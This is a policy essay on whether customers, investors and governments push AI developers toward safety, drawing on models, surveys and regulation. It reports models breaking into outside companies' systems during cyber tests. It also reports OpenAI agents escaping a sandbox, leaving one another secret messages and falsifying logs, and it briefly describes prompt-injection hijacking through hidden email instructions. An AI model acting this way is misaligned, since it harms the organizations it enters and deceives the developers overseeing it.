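ISO 42001 is the only one of the four designed for AI. It requires a company to have a process for finding and treating risks, but it doesn't prescribe a test for biological weapons or set a level of danger at which the company must stop. Anthropic has held a certificate since January 2025. Fifteen months later, its models began entering outside organizations' systems during hacking tests. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Suspends Cyber Evaluations After Finding Claude Accessed Real Company Systems*, a misunderstanding involving a testing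 partner, Irregular, had left the supposedly sealed environments connected to the internet. The standard covers how a company divides responsibilities with its suppliers, so certification doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid failures even in areas the standard addresses.

Business customers can use contracts to obtain promises from a developer, and they commonly ask it not to train on their data and to tell them about breaches. Since January 2025, EU law has also required banks and insurers to obtain inspection and audit rights from technology suppliers that support their critical functions. Those rights cover only the service the customer buys, so they don't extend to a model that the developer is testing privately.

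A buyer may also accept a promise of compensation instead of a safety practice, which can reassure the buyer but doesn't make the model safer. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) notes that, to keep up their sales, AI suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses from certain claims.

Finally, customers can threaten to leave. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that switching between models is getting easier and that customers have the stronger position in contract talks with OpenAI and Anthropic. The only concession it mentions them winning is a discount.

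### Tsoy's model of who pays for safety

Customers' interest in avoiding accidents can lead a developer to spend on safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) mathematically models how much one AI provider would spend when several competing firms build on its language model. One of Tsoy's examples is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. In a similar real case in 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds.

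The decisions come in four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, in competition with one another.

Everyone maximises profit and anticipates the later steps. The provider suffers no direct loss when a chatbot goes wrong, but it cares about safety because the firms will pay higher fees for a safer model.

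A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b/n^β

Here n is the effective number of examples used for safety training, and a is what the unit would cost with a perfectly trained model. The second term is the extra cost of accidents, such as lost reputation or fines. It starts at b and shrinks as n grows, at a rate set by β.

Suppose a booking costs an agency $20 with a perfect model, b is $1 and β is 1. Each extra dollar of cost per booking lowers the agency's yearly profit by $1 million. A safety example costs $100, and the provider's untouched model counts as one example.

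| Effective examples (n) | Cost per booking | Agency's safety spending | Profit lost to accidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $21.00 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 10 | $20.10 | $900 | $100,000 | $100,900 |
| 100 | $20.01 | $9,900 | $10,000 | $19,900 |
| 1,000 | $20.001 | $99,900 | $1,000 | $100,900 |

The agency stops at 100. In general, if A is the profit lost per dollar of unit cost and λ is the price of an example, the firm aims for n = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

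### Too much from the buyers, too little from the provider

Competition raises that target because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes bookings from its rivals. The industry as a whole gains nothing when bookings move between agencies. With ten agencies whose services are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the industry's total profit would be highest at 50 effective examples, but each agency chooses 100. About 97 would maximise what Tsoy calls market welfare, which adds consumers' gains from the service to profit but leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers.

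More competition isn't always better for safety, because it also reduces profits, and a firm that earns less from each booking has less reason to invest in making bookings cheaper.

The provider has the opposite problem. Its training helps all ten agencies at once, but it keeps only part of the gain because it bargains over fees. Its examples are also less relevant to any one agency's work. Suppose their value to an agency grows with the square root of their number, so that 2,500 of them are worth only 50 of the agency's own, and each costs the provider $10. If the agencies keep aiming for 100, the industry would do best with 2,500 examples from the provider. A provider that captures half of the gain through a flat subscription fee supplies only 625.

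The chatbots end up equally safe in this example because each agency makes up for the provider's shortfall, but the industry spends about $81,000 on safety instead of $75,000. If the agencies did no safety work of their own, the shortfall could also make the chatbots less safe. Charging by the token, the unit of text that a model processes, increases the shortfall because such fees discourage use and leave the provider with a smaller share of the gain.

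In an extension of the model, a firm that can switch to a rival provider can negotiate a lower fee, but safety investment doesn't change. This fits the discounts Ramp describes, although developers may be making other concessions privately.

### Audits, fines and subsidies in the model

Tsoy also examines what a regulator could do.

| Intervention | Effect on safety | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for the firms' products | Raises it if the standard exceeds what firms already do | Firms may give up on AI if the standard is too strict |
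| Audit that holds the provider to a minimum | Never lowers it, but firms may cut their own work in response | The provider may leave the market if the minimum is too strict |
| Fines for accidents | Raise it, by increasing b | Lower profits and slower adoption |
| Subsidies for safety work | Raise it if they go to whoever pays for the last bit of safety | Cost public money |

In the travel example, an audit that required 2,500 examples from the provider would save the industry about $6,000 but leave the chatbots no safer, because each agency would cut its own work from 75 examples to 50. The audit would make the chatbots safer only if it required more than 10,000 examples. Fines that quadrupled the cost of accidents would double the safety target to 200.

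Another result is that moving some of the existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider passes the cost on. Adding new liability to what already exists can increase safety if training can prevent most of the accidents.

These results depend on the assumptions that enforcement is perfect, firms are identical and the language model doesn't drive anyone out of business. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only lower-impact errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. The analysis therefore doesn't support the claim that the market will ensure frontier safety.

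### Harms that a buyer would not feel

The exclusion matters because b contains only costs that fall on the buyer. If a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of helping to cause a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $10 million a year. A company that makes up one part in 100,000 of the economy would bear about $100 of that, so it would pay at most that much each year for a precaution worth $10 million a year to society as a whole. It would probably pay nothing, because its own purchase wouldn't determine whether the developer took the precaution.

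Tomei and colleagues are more hopeful about markets, and they are right that businesses dislike uncertainty. Their method values an AI project at its expected return minus a penalty for how much the return could vary. If the penalty is half the standard deviation, a model with an expected return of $10 million and a standard deviation of $4 million is worth $8 million. A steadier model with an expected return of $9 million and a standard deviation of $1 million is worth $8.5 million, so the buyer chooses it. But they acknowledge that the expected return leaves out harm to outsiders unless someone adds it, and they don't claim that market forces alone can protect society.

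This gives a rough way to sort safety practices by whether customers will pay for them.

| Practice | Who mainly suffers without it | Customers' interest |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer invented facts and coding errors | The customer | Strong |
| Protecting customer data | The customer and the people in its records | Strong |
| Making agents hard to hijack | The customer | Strong |
| Monitoring agents in the customer's own systems | The customer | Strong |
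| Securing model weights | Outsiders | Some, where the same controls protect customer data |
| Containing models during tests | Whoever the model attacks | Little |
| Refusing to help with weapons | Outsiders | Little, and mistaken refusals are annoying |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities before release | Outsiders | Little, and testing delays a better product |
| Monitoring models used inside the developer | Outsiders | Little |

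Protecting AI agents from hijacking is a safety practice with commercial value. An attacker can hide instructions in an email that a company's AI agent reads, and the agent may then send the attacker the company's files. Companies will pay to prevent this. The same protection may also help a little with severe risks, because an agent that ignores hidden instructions is harder for a criminal to turn against a power station.

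Misalignment doesn't fit neatly into the table because customers' interest in preventing it depends on who uses the model. Customers have some reason to want developers to check whether a model secretly puts flaws into their software, since that would harm them. They have much less reason to care how a developer supervises a model that only its own researchers use.

### What buyers say they want

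Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) surveyed 3,003 American managers and executives from July 21 to 24. Of those at companies with at least 5,000 employees, 78% called accuracy and quality very important when deciding whether to keep or change AI platforms. Security, privacy and data handling came next at 75%, and 73% said the same of legal, risk and compliance requirements. Total cost ranked eighth of twelve factors, at 52%.

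Companies that had recently changed their AI setup gave similar reasons. Among the largest companies, 49% cited better quality, 48% cited security, privacy or data governance, and 22% cited lower cost. So a developer can win or lose business over security. But the survey's wording links security to the customer's own information, and none of the factors that Morning Consult highlights concerns harm to people outside the company.

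Buyers can also test for accuracy more easily than for rare dangers. Forrester reports that more than 60% of business buyers pay for a trial before committing. A month-long trial can reveal that a model makes mistakes in invoices, but it is very unlikely to reveal that the model would help someone design a pathogen.

Spending data suggest that cost matters more to business customers than it seems to. Ramp handles corporate cards and bills, so it can see what its clients buy. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* looked at Claude Fable 5, which was then the best model on the market and cost about twice as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. After a month, it accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. If few customers will pay double for noticeably better performance, a developer can't count on them to pay for a precaution they can't see.

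### Market share after the break-ins

In late July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed their models' break-ins, providing an imperfect natural test of whether customers punish a poor safety record. The table shows the share of Ramp's business clients that paid each developer. The July figures come from *Cracks in the AI thesis*, September's from *Part 3*, and October's from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). The June row and xAI's September share were calculated from the monthly changes that Ramp reported.

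| Month in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | 3.1% |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | 4.0% |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.1% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 6.3% |

Neither developer lost share overall. OpenAI's share dipped by about 0.2 percentage points in August, then rose by 1.1 points in September, even though another of its agents escaped that month. xAI grew fastest in October. Kharazian attributes that growth to its coding tools and a popular consumer agent, and doesn't mention safety.

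Ramp did not set out to measure the effect of the incidents, and both shares might have grown faster without them. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* explains that the index is skewed towards American businesses and counts only whether a company pays a developer. A customer that halved its spending would still count. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses the same series, so it isn't independent confirmation.

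Spending stalled in August and September. Ramp attributes this mainly to falling prices, and its clients' token use kept rising, which is hard to reconcile with customers leaving over safety.

Customers concerned only with their own systems had a sensible reason not to react. Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards for the tests, and it said that those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in the version it sells. The harm fell on the organizations that the models entered, two of which didn't know about it until Anthropic told them.

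Weak evidence suggests that a principled stand can attract customers. Ramp Economics Lab's *A few underrated trends in AI and software adoption* observes that Anthropic's rise coincided with public popularity over its dispute with the Trump administration about surveillance and drones. But Ramp gives more credit to the company's coding products. The dispute also worried some business customers, so its net effect on sales is unclear.

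### Fewer refusals and faster releases

Customers can also push developers away from safety. A model that refuses a harmless request wastes a paying user's time, and developers compete to reduce such refusals. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it advertised that the new models refused fewer harmless requests than their predecessors.

Reducing mistaken refusals is an improvement if the developer does it by distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, but dangerous if the developer just loosens the filter. Suppose a model receives a million biology questions a day, ten of them from people planning an attack. A strict filter stops nine of the ten but also blocks 1% of the harmless questions, about 10,000. A looser one blocks only 1,000 harmless questions but stops six of the ten attackers. Customers would notice the 9,000 fewer refusals a day but not the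 three additional attackers who got through.

Delaying a model can also cost its developer sales. In the Morning Consult survey, 36% of the largest companies said they might replace a main AI platform within a year, as did 49% of companies with 1,000 to 4,999 employees. The Decoder quotes Kharazian as saying that newcomers can disrupt market leaders "in a matter of months", and reports that Anthropic's share of Ramp's clients quadrupled in the year to April 2026 while OpenAI's barely moved. This shows that customers move quickly to a better product, but not that they would leave over a six-week delay. Many wouldn't need to leave, because only 27% of the largest companies rely on a single platform. The others could use a rival's new model while they waited, but some of that spending might never return to the developer that delayed.

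Some businesses also use cheap Chinese models, whose developers may face fewer demands from Western customers.

### The few buyers with real bargaining power

Most customers are too small to negotiate over how a developer tests its models. But Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's clients. Half of the companies in that top 1% spend more than $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median company spends $16.

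If customers providing 5% of Anthropic's revenue insisted on outside testing before each release, about $1.7 billion over nine months would be at stake, far more than the $100 million delay in the earlier example. Microsoft is in a particularly strong position to make such demands. Its Copilot is approved or in use at 73% of the largest companies in the Morning Consult survey and runs partly on other developers' models, so Microsoft could set conditions for those developers on behalf of thousands of customers.

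Tomei and colleagues cite large buyers in other industries, such as Walmart and Apple, that set labour and environmental standards for their suppliers. These standards show that companies will sometimes pay to prevent harm to others, largely because the public blames the brand on the label for what its suppliers do. If a stolen AI model helped terrorists, people would blame its developer and perhaps the government, but they would be unlikely to blame a bank that used the same model to answer emails.

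The customers that spend the most on AI are also unlikely to push for caution. Kharazian describes them as mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Such customers want the next coding model as soon as possible. If they agreed to boycott a developer together, they would risk breaking antitrust law.

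As a first step, a buyer that already requests a SOC 2 report could also request the kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose, covering deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. They observe that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a safety test, or whether a developer softened or withheld bad results. Most purchasing departments could not judge such details themselves, but they could require the auditor's conclusion, just as they rely on an accountant's opinion without checking the books.

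## Developers that most levers miss

Large customers have power over OpenAI and Anthropic because both companies need their money. Customers have much less power over a lab that sells nothing, a foreign lab that gives its weights away, or how a developer handles a model it uses only in-house. Most of the other levers are also weak in these cases.

### A lab with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has no sales to lose and doesn't plan to have any in the near future, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia just invested in a company that sells nothing* (2026). Its main source of pressure is therefore its investors. But co-founder Ilya Sutskever has disclosed a $7 billion stake in OpenAI, so he depends less on outside money than most founders do.

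Nvidia was in a strong position to ask for safety conditions when it invested in SSI in July. It was offering money and its newest chips, which are scarce. Nvidia (2026) also announced that it had first obtained "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research, which is more than any regulator is known to have had. It could have required an outside review of SSI's safety work in return, but the announcement mentions no such condition. Nvidia had little commercial reason to ask for one, since SSI will spend the money on Nvidia hardware and would need less hardware if it slowed down.

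SSI's growth could bring it under some laws. California's computing threshold is ten times the EU's, and SSI expects its computing power to grow tenfold. A lab that had just reached the EU's threshold could reach California's by using all of that increase in one training run. It would then have to report critical safety incidents even if it sold nothing. But California keeps no register of frontier developers (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*), so officials might not know that a secretive lab had reached the threshold.

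SSI may well be more careful than its rivals, because it has no release dates to meet. Outsiders can't check.

### Models used only in-house

Labs with many customers also run models that nobody outside the company can use. Kwon and Casper explain that these can be more dangerous than the versions on sale because employees often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and a developer may let an internal model change its code or start training runs. During the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

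The table draws on Kwon and Casper's comparison of three laws and a federal bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

| Law or bill | Does it cover internal use? | What officials receive without asking |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, but no court has ruled on it | The safety framework and reports of serious incidents. A detailed report on a model is due only when it goes on the market |
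| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large developers, which must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house. The law doesn't define that word | Confidential summaries, normally every three months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, in nearly the same words, for models with some connection to New York | The same summaries, plus a statement identifying each large developer |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Only partly. Developers must hand over code and weights on request, but the ban on deploying a model without complying applies only to outside release | Nothing about a purely internal model, so officials must already know whom to ask |

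*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the EU's AI Act applies to internal deployment. Kwon and Casper are more confident that it does. In their view, a developer that connects a model to its own tools and data has put an AI system into service for its own use.

Even where a law clearly covers internal use, the reports it requires can quickly go out of date. A company might assess a model in January, then train it further and give it new tools throughout February. By March the model could be far more capable, but the company may have judged each change too small to report. By contrast, nuclear inspectors in the United States work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

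Outside investigators have had access to developers only on the developers' terms. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the Hugging Face incident. Mission Local reports that OpenAI restricted them to an 18-day period from June 26, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. The two groups also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

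The investigators still found that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. The falsified logs suggest that the models deceived their developer, which strengthens the case that SB 53 required a report. But before the investigators published, the state had decided that the law did not require one, and the law's exception for behaviour during tests might still apply.

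Older, more general laws may cover more developers. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests, one of which involved an unreleased model. Neither claim depends on SB 53's computing and revenue thresholds, so a win for the state would put every lab in California on notice, including SSI. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified.

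But Bonta could sue only because OpenAI had made its role public. Other developers may conclude from the lawsuit that it is safer to say nothing. A duty to report near misses would change that, because failing to report one would itself be an offence.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max

External pressure can achieve less once a foreign lab has released its model's weights, as two Chinese models from late 2026 show. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing the weights, so it can still cut off a dangerous user, fix the model or withdraw it. A foreign government can pressure Alibaba by threatening its overseas business. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, so it can't monitor or update the copies that other people run. As a start-up, it may also own little that an American or European court could seize.

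Whether either model crosses the legal thresholds is uncertain, but a rough estimate is possible for Moonshot's. Training takes about six operations for each parameter that the model uses, multiplied by the number of tokens it trains on. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, had a trillion parameters, used about 32 billion of them for any one token, and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. K3.1 Pro belongs to the three-trillion-parameter class. With the same proportions and the same amount of text, its training would have taken

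6 × (96 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 9 × 10^24 operations

That is just under the EU's threshold of 10^25, before counting any later training. Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 would take about eleven times as much text. So K3.1 Pro may well be above the EU's threshold and below California's, though Moonshot could have changed any of these proportions. Outsiders can't make even this estimate for Qwen4-Max without knowing its parameter count.

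American products already use earlier models from both companies. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Airbnb has used Alibaba's models in customer support.

Moonshot nevertheless adopted a safety practice that no Western authority is known to have demanded. It removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training, saying it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. The previous model had scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have made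 on this test.

This precaution suits an open model because anyone who runs the weights can remove a filter around them, but restoring a missing skill takes data and more training. The remaining skill is considerable, though, and a determined attacker could add to it.

Moonshot hasn't publicly credited any outside pressure for the decision. About a week before the announcement, China proposed export controls that included a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware. A company can't retrain a large model in a week, so the published draft can't have been the original cause. But Moonshot may have expected the rules, because officials had been consulting the industry since the first half of the year.

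It also had reasons to want goodwill in Washington. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of possibly copying American models on a large scale and training on systems it wasn't authorized to obtain, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. That month, the committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, was alarmed by reports of a Chinese open-weight model that matched leading American systems at finding software flaws (Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*).

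### What Beijing requires

A lab beyond the reach of Western regulators may still face a strong regulator at home. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require companies to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China if they offer the public a service that could influence opinion. A national standard from 2025 describes how to screen training data and test a model's answers. It deals mainly with banned political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of other people's rights. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

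China's regulator can order a company to correct a fault or suspend its service. This lever is strong because a Chinese lab that refuses could lose its home market. But the Interim Measures exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public in China, so the gap for in-house use exists there too.

Chinese rules on catastrophic risk are less specific. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which Chinese authorities published in September 2025, warns that humans could lose control of AI and that AI could help people develop biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but it is only guidance. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks but doesn't specify which tests a developer must run.

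The new export rules come closer to controlling open-weight releases. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed restrictions on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) explains that they also require companies to register exports of the listed technologies until the new catalogue takes effect. Before licensing such technology for use abroad, a company must give details including the recipient, destination, purpose and estimated value.

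DeepSeek and another Chinese lab, MiniMax, had completed the approval process for deploying models overseas within a week, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). MiniMax confirmed it had registered some recent and forthcoming models. The commerce ministry has promised simplified licensing for open-source exports (Reuters' *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use*), so the process may be mostly paperwork.

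Registration lets Beijing act before a lab publishes its weights, when it can still stop a dangerous model from spreading. But the details that Exame lists don't include safety test results. The draft also exempts access through an app, website or programming interface, even when the underlying model is restricted. The controls therefore mainly keep the technology in China, and foreigners could still use a dangerous model that runs on Chinese servers.

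Beijing showed it is willing to enforce its export policy when it forced Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese roots. If registration included a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, Beijing could impose that test on labs that neither Brussels nor California can easily compel.

### Denying chips and setting conditions

The United States has more power over what Chinese labs need for training than over the labs themselves. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets such rentals.

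Chip suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips at full power, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 750 of them would take about a year to reach the EU's training threshold and more than ten years to reach the American one. A Chinese lab could still use that much power to adapt a model or serve customers, but not to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

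The rule also makes cloud hosts and their suppliers investigate customers. A supplier must find out whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own a data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping (The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a data centre can't avoid the rule by training a model itself and supplying it to a Chinese company.

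The rule may face a legal challenge. The department had advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its export regulations, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as an apparent expansion of the department's authority.

Denying a lab chips slows it down but doesn't make it adopt a safety practice. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The licence requirement depends on who the customer is and how much computing power it gets, not on how it tests its models.

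Suppose rented chips are worth $500 million a year to a lab, and outside testing would cost it $50 million. A flat ban costs the lab $500 million whether or not it tests, so the ban gives it no reason to test. If the lab could keep the chips by admitting testers, doing so would leave it $450 million better off. In the earlier model, the chips would then be part of R, the business a developer loses by refusing.

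Such an offer would be hard to make work. American officials would have to trust tests of a model in China, and Beijing might forbid its labs from admitting foreign testers. The US government also wants to slow Chinese AI, so it may prefer a ban to a deal. A ban could make a lab less careful, like the players who fell behind in the race experiment.

### Rules for hosts and users

Many companies that use an open-weight model pay someone else to run it, and a government may be able to regulate the host even if it can't regulate the developer. In August 2026, 60% of the American requests handled by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese (Uren 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). A law could require large hosts to watch for misuse, or to refuse to run any powerful model that an approved tester hadn't examined.

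Current law does little of this. The United States has no general requirement for a model-sharing platform such as Hugging Face to test models before it offers them for download. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that builds a model into a product and sells it in the EU takes on the developer's duties if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market. That company may be less able than the developer to test or change the model.

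American politicians have so far focused on where a model comes from. On November 20, Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes the report's 12 recommendations, which include barring Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

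The proposed bar would extend an order that already keeps DeepSeek out of federal civilian systems. It might affect buyers quickly. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". But a ban based on origin gives the developer no reason to improve, since Moonshot would lose the same federal business whether or not it removed cyberattack material from its training. Requiring models from every country to pass the same outside test would reward the labs that passed.

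According to Outlook India, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that a wider ban on freely downloadable models could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Chan and another analyst thought purchasing rules and published security findings would be more workable.

Uren considers the House report's account of the security risks vague. He notes that DoorDash, one of the companies the report examined, already treats its models' outputs as untrusted. Such precautions protect DoorDash but don't restrain a criminal who downloads the same model.

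### Whether business would move elsewhere

Critics of strict rules argue that if a government regulates only the companies it can reach, customers will move to the others. Even Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, accepts part of the premise. He told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle", because anyone can already download and alter countless models, many of them developed abroad.

The cost of safety practices alone is unlikely to drive away many paying customers. Four $100 million delays a year would cost Anthropic about 0.9% of its annual revenue at its 2026 pace. Uren reports that American models can already cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Most customers who accept that difference would probably accept a further 1% price increase.

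Losing a technical lead might matter more. If the best Chinese model were six months behind, a six-week test before each American release would cut the lead to about four and a half months. If the American labs worked on their next models during the tests, the lead wouldn't keep shrinking. But some customers might decide the smaller lead no longer justified the price.

The usual reply is that the most capable models still come from companies within reach of American and European law, so new dangers are likely to appear there first, and testing those models gives everyone else time to prepare. This reply is strongest for accidents inside a lab, since better containment at OpenAI prevents break-ins by OpenAI's models whatever Moonshot does. It is weaker for deliberate misuse, because an attacker will look for the least protected model that can do the job and may need to wait only a few months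 for an open one.

Rules for hosts would only partly help with that problem. They could stop a criminal from renting a dangerous model from a large cloud company, but not from running downloaded weights on private machines. OpenRouter's figures don't capture that private use either.

Rules can also slow developers outside their reach. The House chairs allege that some Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and trained their own models on those answers. If so, requiring companies to detect such copying would leave Chinese labs further behind, and protecting model weights from theft would block an even faster way to gain the same abilities.
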